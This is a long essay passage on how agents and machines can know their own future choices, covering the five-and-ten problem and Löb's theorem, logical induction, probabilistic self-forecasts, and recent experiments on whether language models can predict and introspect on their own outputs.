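Someone who has made a decision usually knows what she is going to do without having studied her own behaviour. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler explain in *Agency and Evidence* that Anscombe thought the reasons behind an intention show what would be good to bring about, not what is likely to happen.

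Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart similarly argued in 1958 that a person can be certain of her future action either because she has evidence or because she has decided for reasons. If she claims to be certain purely from evidence, such as her past record, she implies that the action is not fully up to her. David Velleman called the freedom that deciding gives a chooser *epistemic freedom*. If Anna knows that believing "I will take the train" will make her take it, and that the same is true of the bus, she is entitled to adopt either belief, because whichever she adopts will be true.

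Deciding does not always produce knowledge. Marušić and Schwenkler compare deciding with doing a sum by hand. The calculation alone is enough for someone to know the answer. But if she learns that she often makes mistakes in such sums, she may no longer know it, even if she got this one right. A runner with a 20 per cent chance of giving up can sincerely decide to run the marathon without knowing that she will.

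The three-move program from earlier can show what would correspond to this in a machine. The version below announces its move before playing it.

```
scores:  A = 3, B = 7, C = 5
set choice to the move with the highest score
print "I will play", choice
play choice
```

Suppose a program scores its possible moves, stores the highest-scoring one in a memory cell called "choice", and then announces and plays the move in that cell. Another routine could make the same announcement by finding the program's most frequent move in past games. Both may print "I will play B". But if a programmer raises the score of C to 9, the program announces and plays C, while the other routine still prints B. The program's announcement is correct because "choice" controls both the announcement and the move.

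The machine has no information here that others could not get, since a technician who reads the cell also learns the move in advance. But the technician's belief has no effect on the move, whereas the content of the cell causes it. The program's version of epistemic freedom is that the announcement would be true whichever of the three moves the cell contained. Truth therefore cannot be the program's reason for selecting B, so it has to select B based on the scores. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an informal forum post, similarly suggests that an agent with several self-confirming beliefs about its next act should adopt the most effective one. A machine could also settle on a bad self-confirming belief, even if all of its reasoning is valid.

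### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and whose only goal is to get the most money. They write both the program, A, and its world, U, as code. Each can refer to the other's code by the same method that lets a program print its own code.

```
A:  search for a long time for a proof of a statement of the form
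        "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and
         if A returns 10 then U returns y"
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A returns 10, return 10
    if A returns 5, return 5
```

A's proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. If A's search is long enough, it always returns 5. This is surprising because 10 dollars is more than 5, so it seems that A should never find a proof that makes it return 5.

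Part of the reason is that, in this kind of logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the statement is true whatever q is. So if A returns 5, both "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, then U returns a million" are true.

The rest of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so a trustworthy system cannot do so. Löb's proof uses a self-referring sentence, S, which means "if S is provable, then P is true".

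1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it also proves "S is provable". Combined with S itself, this gives P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, the system proves that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. That is exactly what S means, so the system has now proved S.
4. It can therefore also prove that S is provable, and P follows.

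In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. A then finds a proof in which 5 dollars beats nothing, and returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this itself, because steps 1 to 4 only follow the code.
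6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

Because A's search has a limit, the exact argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit has to be large.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. A leaves the 10 dollars because it has proved that taking them would bring nothing, and this is true only because A leaves them. The argument is circular but valid, so A can't correct it by thinking longer. Löb's theorem also causes problems outside choices about money. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and proposes weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

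A is a slightly unfair example, because its code returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that searches for proofs of what each action yields, shortest first, and takes the better action. It takes the 10 dollars, because the correct proof is very short. But if U is rewritten to give the same results in a more complicated way, the spurious proof can be shorter.

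### Taking whatever one has proved one will not take

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a rule, proposed by the researcher Vladimir Nesov, that blocks spurious proofs. Under this rule, the agent A runs an extra check before it considers the consequences of its actions.

```
for each action a:
    if there is a proof that A does not return a, return a
```

Suppose the system has a proof, within reach of A's search, that A does not return 10. A finds the proof and immediately returns 10. The system can follow this run step by step, so it also proves that A returns 10, which contradicts the first proof. A consistent system therefore has no such proof within A's reach, and the same reasoning applies to 5. A also can't prove that it will take the 10 dollars, because it could then easily derive that it will not take the 5, and the rule would make it take the 5.

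The rule also blocks the spurious proof that if A returns 10, U returns 0. A can easily prove from U's code that if A returns 10, U returns 10. Together, the two results would prove that A does not return 10, and A cannot find such a proof if its proof system is consistent. A therefore correctly compares 10 dollars with 5 and takes the 10.

Researchers call this rule "playing chicken with the universe". It resembles the contrary program that defeats every general predictor, except that here acting against the prediction protects the choice. A person who trusts the axioms can still work out that A takes the 10 dollars, but A cannot use that argument, because no consistent system of this kind can prove that its own axioms are trustworthy. Once A has finished, a record of its run also proves what it did, but that proof is too long for A's search to have found beforehand.

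Benson-Tilsen asked whether a gentler method would work for an idealized program that can look up whether any statement is provable. For each action, the program tries possible payoffs in a fixed order, which it knows, and stores the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. If it tries 0 first for the 10-dollar bill and 5 first for the 5-dollar bill, it takes the 5-dollar bill. If it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action, it takes the 10-dollar bill. The second order works like Nesov's rule, because if the program could prove that it will not take an action, it would store the highest possible payoff for that action. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other kind of order guarantees the best result for programs of this type.

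### What remains unsolved

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the program seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

A probabilistic agent has a related problem. The usual way to calculate the probability of a result given an action is to divide the probability that both occur by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it will not take the 10 dollars, this means dividing zero by zero. Levi's weak thesis is therefore right about agents that evaluate options this way, since they must not rule out any option in advance. This does not support the strong thesis, because any probability above zero avoids the problem.

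An agent that gives each option at least a small probability can still compare them badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would then be malfunctioning. If this is why it goes left, it has never properly considered the right-hand path.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns the action's consequences. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to do so. Even then, the results of taking an action at random may not show what would follow from choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, but if the agent stole as a matter of policy,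 the interviewer would see that and not hire it.

The three-move program avoids all this because its programmer wrote its moves as inputs to a scoring routine. If A had such a routine, it could compare 5 with 10 without working out which it would take. But Demski and Garrabrant consider agents that are part of the world they reason about. For these agents, there may be no clear place to make the cut that McCarthy's definition of "can" requires. For instance, if two copies of a program must choose separately, it is unclear whether each should imagine changing only its own move or both moves.

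Demski and Garrabrant have no general account of how such an agent should consider an action that it will not take. People seem to manage this. Someone choosing between 5 dollars and 10 dollars may know that she will take the 10, and think that she would have to be blind to take the 5, without this strange thought leading her to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how poorly anyone understands what choosing involves, even when everything else about the situation is known. They do not predict that intelligent machines will get stuck on it.

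### Which self-predictions disturb a choice

Whether a forecast affects a choice depends on how the chooser uses the forecast. Suppose the three-move program has a forecast of its own move in memory, and B still scores highest. The table shows which move the program plays after two different forecasts.

| Use of the forecast | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it, or reports it to anyone who asks | plays B | plays B |
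| Dismisses all other moves as impossible | plays A | plays B |
| Avoids the move in the forecast | plays B | plays C |

In the top row, the scoring routine never reads the forecast, so neither a right nor a wrong forecast affects the choice. A chooser in McCarthy's sense therefore need not be ignorant of what it will choose. The forecast can also be useful, for example to another program that has to prepare for the move.

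In the other rows, the program either follows the forecast or goes against it, and either response can keep it from playing its best move. A program that follows the forecast can make a bad one come true, much as A does when it takes the 5 dollars.

A forecast that affects a choice does not always make the choice worse. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* questions Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to act on what one is likely to do. If someone enjoys doing the opposite of what he expects of himself, his expectation affects how much he will enjoy each option, so he has a reason to take it into account. The smoker also has good reason to use her forecast, since a high risk of relapse makes a plan with support more valuable than one without. In both cases, the forecast changes what the options are worth. In the five-and-ten problem, A's proof about its own behaviour does not change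 what the 10-dollar bill is worth. It only prevents A from taking that value into account.

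## Whether a machine can expect one result and get another

The three-move program can store a forecast of its own move without changing its choice, and the forecast could be a probability instead of a single move. But standard probability theory gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what a reasoner knows, and a machine's output follows from its program, starting state and input. A machine that knew all three would have to give every possible output a probability of 0 or 1, so it could have no reasonable doubt about its result. Saying that it does not know the result yet would mean only that the result is missing from its memory, or that someone watching is in doubt.

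### Why an ideal reasoner is never surprised by a calculation

If A implies B, then B is true in every possible situation where A is true, so B must be at least as probable as A. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues apply this rule to the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible situation, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. Anyone who follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

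Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program can be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, or she may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. Only an observation can tell her how the coin landed, and probability theory has a rule for revising beliefs after an observation. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. She can reduce it just by thinking, but probability theory does not account for it.

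An ideal reasoner, who obeys the theory perfectly, gives probability 1 to the correct result of every calculation, so the surprisal of that result is log2(1/1), or 0 bits. A hardware fault could still surprise this reasoner by corrupting what a machine prints. A machine without access to its own code can also be unsure of its output, as with the coin. The theory rules out surprise only for a reasoner who already has everything needed to work out the result. It assumes that a mind that has a fact also has all the consequences of that fact, which Turing called a fallacy.

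Defenders of the theory justify its strong demands with a Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a Dutch book as a combination of bets that deductive logic alone shows to entail a sure loss. The argument relies on Ramsey's link between credences and bets, by which someone whose credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1 will sell a 1-dollar ticket on it for 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, she loses 90 cents in every possible situation, so her credence looks irrational. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that she does not. Her loss may come from a calculation she has not done rather than from faulty reasoning.

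### Savage's bet

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised the difficulty in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit. If the prize is 1 dollar and the computer time costs 5, she loses at least 4 dollars by complying. Savage asked whether anyone could extend the theory to take account of the cost of thinking.

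The digit may be so remote that nobody can compute it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit and supposes that readers will give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth. There is evidence for that figure, though no proof. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* treats known digits of pi and three other constants as data, and finds overwhelming support for the hypothesis that all digits occur equally often. An ideal reasoner would not need such evidence, because it would already know all the digits.

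In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper), the philosopher Ian Hacking takes up Savage's example and relaxes the theory so that its rules depend on what a person knows, not on everything that follows from it. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having put the two together. Until she has found that one statement implies another, she may give the second a lower credence than the first. Likewise, a machine can be unsure of a result until it has run the routine that derives it. The relaxed theory permits a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7, but it also permits 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind do not settle which probability to use before the implication is known.

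I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, recognized the problem by 1950. He later described probabilities that change through thinking, without any new observation, and called them dynamic. For example, a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning rises and falls as the program searches further ahead, although the pieces have not moved.

On a common definition, a statement is informative if it rules out possibilities. A valid deduction rules out only what its premises already ruled out, so by that definition no deduction or calculation could ever inform anyone. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". Around 1970, he answered that some descriptions of the world contain a contradiction that nobody can see at first. A reasoner must treat such a description as possible until she finds the contradiction, and ruling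 it out adds to what Hintikka called *surface information*. Deduction never adds to *depth information*, because that counts only the descriptions that really are consistent.

No general procedure can calculate depth information, because none can find every hidden contradiction. A reasoner with finite means therefore has to work with surface information, and in that sense a machine can learn something new from the result of a calculation. However, Hintikka's measure assigns no surface information to puzzles built only from "and", "or" and "not", even though some of them are extremely hard to solve.

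### A forecast about a prime number

Suppose a program is about to test whether 1,000,000,000,039 is prime by dividing it by every odd number from 3 to 999,999. If it finds no divisor, the test takes 499,999 divisions. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N numbers near a large N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10^12, that is about one in 27.63. Even numbers of this size are never prime, so the share among odd numbers is twice as high.

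```
probability of "prime"     =  2 / 27.63         =  0.0724
surprisal of "prime"       =  log2(1 / 0.0724)  =  3.8 bits
surprisal of "not prime"   =  log2(1 / 0.9276)  =  0.1 bits
```

The number is prime, so the result has a surprisal of 3.8 bits, even though the number was prime before anyone wrote the program. The forecast is still good. Over many odd numbers of this size, a program that always forecasts 7.2 per cent has an average surprisal of about 0.37 bits per number, compared with 1 bit for a program that treats every number as a coin toss.

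The forecast also changes in the way Good described, as the program does more work on the same number without observing anything new. If 3, 5 and 7 all fail to divide the number, the probability that it is prime rises to about 16 per cent. The probability is about 30 per cent if no prime below 100 divides it, and about 45 per cent if no prime below 1,000 does.

Before the first division, the program can predict that its forecast will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. An odd number has a 45.7 per cent chance of having no factor of 3, 5 or 7. If it has none, the forecast rises to 15.8 per cent; otherwise, the forecast falls to zero. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average 0.457 × 0.158, or 7.2 per cent, the same as the starting forecast.

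But if a mathematician works out the 7.2 per cent on paper and the program only divides, the 3.8 bits measure the mathematician's surprise. The expectation is the program's own only if the program makes the forecast, stores it until the test ends, and compares it with the result.

```
set forecast to 2 / ln(n)
set result to the outcome of the division test on n
if result is "prime", set surprisal to log2(1 / forecast)
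otherwise, set surprisal to log2(1 / (1 − forecast))
if surprisal is greater than 3, run the test again
```

The last line repeats the test after an unusual result, in case of a hardware fault. If a technician changes the stored forecast to 0.5, "prime" has a surprisal of only 1 bit and the program does not repeat the test. So the forecast affects what the machine does, whatever anyone watching it expects. "Probability" is a human label for a number in memory, but it is not an arbitrary one, because the number matches how often such results occur and the program uses it to decide which results need checking. The Collatz program has no such number. Its memory lacks the answer before the run, but calling the program *uncertain* about the answer is only a way of describing it.

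This forecast is about the number, and a forecast about the program's own output can differ from it. Suppose the program has to stop after 100,000 divisions and print "unknown" if it has found no divisor. The number still has a 7.2 per cent chance of being prime, but the program will never print "prime" for a number of this size, because confirming that a number is prime takes all 499,999 divisions. To predict its own output correctly, the program has to represent its time limit, which is a fact about itself.

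### A market in unproved statements

The 7.2 per cent came from the prime number theorem, but there is no such theorem for most programs. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general standard for the probabilities a machine assigns before it has finished calculating. They imagine a market in which every mathematical statement has a share, worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the machine's probability for the statement. A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, outputs more theorems each day.

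Each trader is a program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. The time it needs to plan its trades for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and its orders must change continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that is consistent with simple logic and the theorems announced so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its losses on these valuations never exceed some fixed limit but its gains have no limit.

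Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars, because at least one of the two statements must be true.

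A *logical inductor* is a machine whose prices no trader can exploit if the trader's computing power is also limited. This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, which protects even against a bookmaker who knows every logical truth.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single large trader, keeping each within a budget. It then looks for prices at which, roughly speaking, the large trader would gain nothing by buying or selling. Such prices exist for the same reason that a dial has a correct public forecast if it responds continuously to the forecast.

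### What a logical inductor expects

If a fast program can detect a pattern in which statements are true, the prices must eventually reflect it, or a trader could use it to make unlimited profits. A machine can therefore learn what kind of output to expect from a program long before it can compute the output. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input n, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. A logical inductor eventually learns to give a probability close to 1, by day n at the latest, to the statement that the output for n is one of these values, even though running the program on n might take far longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the same theory, describes this as outpacing the process that supplies the theorems.

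When a logical inductor finds no usable pattern, it relies on frequencies. For extremely remote digits of pi, it learns to give each statement of the form "this digit is a 7" a probability near 10 per cent until it has time to compute the digit. The proof assumes that no quick method can pick out in advance a group of these digits in which 7 is more or less common. The digits are not random, but they look random to a reasoner with such limited computing power.

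A machine can assign the right probabilities and still have a terrible record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in which one remote digit of pi settles the first, another settles the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. Each statement is true if its digit is even. A machine that cannot predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 50 per cent. But the tenth digit settles a billion statements, so if it is even, the machine will have given 50 per cent to a billion true statements in a row.

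A logical inductor computes its prices deterministically, and it can also price statements about those prices, such as "the price of A on day n is above 70 cents". Over time, it learns to give such statements a probability near 1 if they are true and near 0 if they are false, unless the price is very close to 70 cents.

That exception makes it possible to handle a sentence about its own probability. Let X be the sentence "the price of X on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, X is true and its shares are too cheap. If the price is 80 cents or more, X is false and its shares are too expensive. Like the contrary program, X makes every confident forecast wrong. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would satisfy them. But their orders have to change continuously, so they stop trading at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that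 the prices of such sentences approach 80 cents as n increases, coming so close that no trader can tell which side of 80 cents the price is on.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend can read her exact beliefs with a brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If she becomes confident that the claim is true, she makes it false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, she makes it true. Her probability ends up so close to 80 per cent that she cannot tell whether the scanner will show it below that figure.

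The inductor itself computes the exact price of X on day n, so its uncertainty is about a result of its own procedure. The right degree of confidence is about 80 per cent. A program that only searches for proofs about its own choice, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, cannot have an intermediate degree of confidence.

As with the primality forecast, a logical inductor's current price for a claim comes, over time, to match the average price it expects on a later day. It can expect the price to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

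### Too slow to run

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor could have absurd prices for the first billion days and still meet the standard. No computable formula gives the time that every statement's price will take to settle. A program with such a formula could search for a proof of a statement and, at the same time, for a price that had settled below 1 dollar. It would always find one or the other, so it could determine whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic.

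The algorithm does not determine which calculations are worth doing either, so it does not answer Savage's question about when a digit is worth computing. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, which can include bets on remote digits of pi. It considers simple programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. It keeps testing these programs and follows the ones whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. If a digit looks random, the agent learns to value a bet on it at the bet's average payoff.

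In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study estimates that mathematicians often make without proof, such as multiplying the probabilities of two events that have no known connection. They list properties that a general method for such estimates should have, and report that no existing method has them all. The primality forecast is therefore still typical of the methods used in practice, since it works for one kind of question and relies on a formula that somebody found for it.

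### Surprisal, failed forecasts and felt surprise

Any machine that stores probabilities for its possible results can calculate a result's surprisal, a measure of how improbable it was, as a language model can for each word it produces. A forecast can be wrong only if the machine predicts one result, for example by picking "not prime" as the more likely answer.

A logical inductor sets prices instead of making such commitments, but its mistakes still affect later prices. A trader that bought shares in a false statement loses money, which leaves it a smaller budget for influencing those prices.

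Neither surprisal nor a failed forecast involves any feeling. Surprise tends to make people stop what they are doing and look again, and the primality program does something similar when it repeats its test. A few lines of arithmetic fully explain the repetition and give no reason to think that the program feels anything. This example does not rule out that some machine could feel surprise, which depends on what consciousness is. By the Blums' definition, a mismatch between forecast and result would be a conscious thought if their machine broadcast it to all its processors. Someone who rejects that definition can reply that the machine has only registered the mismatch in more places.

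## What present AI systems know about what they are about to output

A language model such as GPT-4o or Claude writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a neural network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. How much such a system can know about its future output depends on how far ahead that output is and on whether the uncertainty comes from the network or the sampler.

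### What is fixed and what is random

The network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it generates text. The weights and the text so far determine a score for each possible next token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities.

```
probability of token i = exp(score of i / T)
                         / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)
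```

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose a model has to name an animal, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 60 per cent for "cat", 30 for "bear" and 10 for "bat". The sampler takes a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "cat" if the number is below 0.6, "bear" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "bat" if it is higher. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at temperature zero the sampler always returns "cat".

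If the sampler draws a token with a probability of 0.01, its surprisal is log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. The program that tested a number for primality could remove its uncertainty by finishing its divisions, but no further calculation would let the network predict which token the sampler will draw, because the random number is not among the network's inputs. Even if a model could predict its own probabilities perfectly, the animal would still have an average surprisal of 1.3 bits. The random number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, so the computer as a whole is still deterministic, even though the network lacks one of the things that determine the output.

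Tokens further ahead are uncertain because the calculation that determines them is unfinished. One pass through the network gives probabilities for the next token only, and later probabilities depend on which tokens the sampler draws in between. If there are two likely tokens at each of the next 19 steps, more than 500,000 likely sequences can precede the twentieth token, and its exact probability depends on all of them. At temperature zero there is only one sequence, but the ordinary way to find the twentieth token is still to generate the first nineteen. The theorems on self-prediction do not rule out a shortcut for a particular network and text, so whether a network represents any of its later output in advance has to be tested by experiment.

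### Different answers without a random draw

At temperature zero the sampler makes no random choice, yet the same model can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the cause in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (1 + 10^17) − 10^17 comes to 0, because rounding removes the 1, while 1 + (10^17 − 10^17) comes to 1.

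A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, which alters the results very slightly. If two tokens have almost the same score, that tiny difference can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The lab ran one question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Its engineers then rewrote the routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

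Each run was deterministic, given everything the server was processing. Other users' requests acted as an extra input, which neither the person asking nor the network had access to.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In a 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked for plans inside one of its models. Its researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and picked out patterns that correspond to particular concepts. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which was about a carrot and ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

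The researchers then changed these patterns to test whether they affected the output. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words in the line also changed, so the pattern at the line break steered the whole line towards its last word.

The language model represents a word as the one that will end the line and selects earlier words to fit it. This is similar to the program that stores its move before announcing and playing it. The Collatz program differs because it holds the right peak early without marking it as final. However, the language model's plan covers only the end of the line, and the model had two candidate words active at once.

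The study doesn't show that the model could have reported its plan. A model can use an internal state without being able to describe it, as another example in the study illustrates. The model added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) cites this kind of failure as a reason not to assume that a model's account of itself is accurate.

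### Predicting properties of one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict features of answers they had not given. A typical question quotes a prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asks for the second character of the model's answer to it. If the model would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Asking for the whole answer would be too easy, because the model could simply respond to the quoted prompt and ignore the words around it. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers checked each prediction by giving the same model the quoted prompt in a separate conversation at temperature zero.

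Before any special training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained the models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour from six sets of tasks and tested them on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model could get better at predicting itself just by learning general facts about its behaviour, which an outsider could learn too. The researchers therefore trained other models on the same facts. If a model still predicts itself better than those models do, it may have access to something that they lack.

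| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |

More training data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and its old one 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that relied only on facts from its earlier training would have kept predicting the old answers.

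Training also improved the models' predictions of their own probabilities. If a model answers "cat", "bear" and "bat" with the probabilities given above, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. Llama's average error on a task of this kind fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on itself, while training on GPT-4o's side of the comparison reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples included only each model's most likely answer, so they didn't show how likely the alternatives were.

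Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A network asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. They call this speculation because they did not examine the mechanism. The network would not need a description of itself, as self-simulating programs usually do, because its own weights are already processing the quoted prompt.

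This would also explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and why even the trained GPT-4o did not beat the simple guessing rule on the third word of its answer. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which may be enough to compute the first token and one of its properties, but a character's name might come fifty tokens later, after fifty passes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also lists limited computational depth among the likely obstacles to full self-simulation, and calls what current models have only "quasi-introspection".

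### Whether similarity explains the advantage

GPT-4o and Llama differ in design and training, so each is a rather poor stand-in for the other. Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the gap. According to Lindsey's summary, they found that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than this pattern would suggest.

Song and colleagues also proposed a demanding standard for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes it as requiring a model's report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song's group applied this standard to an earlier claim that a model could report its own temperature setting. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the model generally reported a high temperature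 when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

The similarity objection is strong against privileged access but much weaker against self-simulation. If a model predicts its answer by running the quoted prompt through its own weights, an exact copy will predict the answer equally well, and a close relative nearly as well, which is consistent with Song's finding. The changed-behaviour experiment does not settle the matter either, because the changed GPT-4o is also more similar to itself than to its earlier version. But even if an outsider could make the same prediction, a model that correctly predicts "o" has represented a fact about its answer before giving it.

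In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without training them for the task. In one test, a model had to name a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer it would give, again without written reasoning. Scores ranged from 38.2 to 60.4 per cent. Across four kinds of task, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The comparison does not adjust for how similar the models are, so it does not rule out Song's explanation.

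The researchers also used ethical dilemmas to test whether a model can predict further ahead. For each dilemma, they had the model reason in writing ten times to estimate how often it chose each of the two options. They then asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning, and separately asked for an immediate answer. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it was not just reporting its first reaction.

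Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests something more modest. When asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of a text, more widely over the dilemma. Copying that attention pattern at one layer into the immediate-answer runs accounted for 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of run. The researchers conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model anticipates its reasoned choice by considering the dilemma a little more carefully. The reasoning that would produce that choice has not started, so the model has no finished decision to draw on.

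### Knowing one's habits

A model can also predict its answer from its general tendencies. *Tell Me About Yourself* reports that models trained on examples of risky economic decisions could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples never stated that policy. Lindsey cites related work in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes of the options. The model then reported those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Such knowledge helps a model predict its decision about a new bet, even if the model has done no work on that bet.

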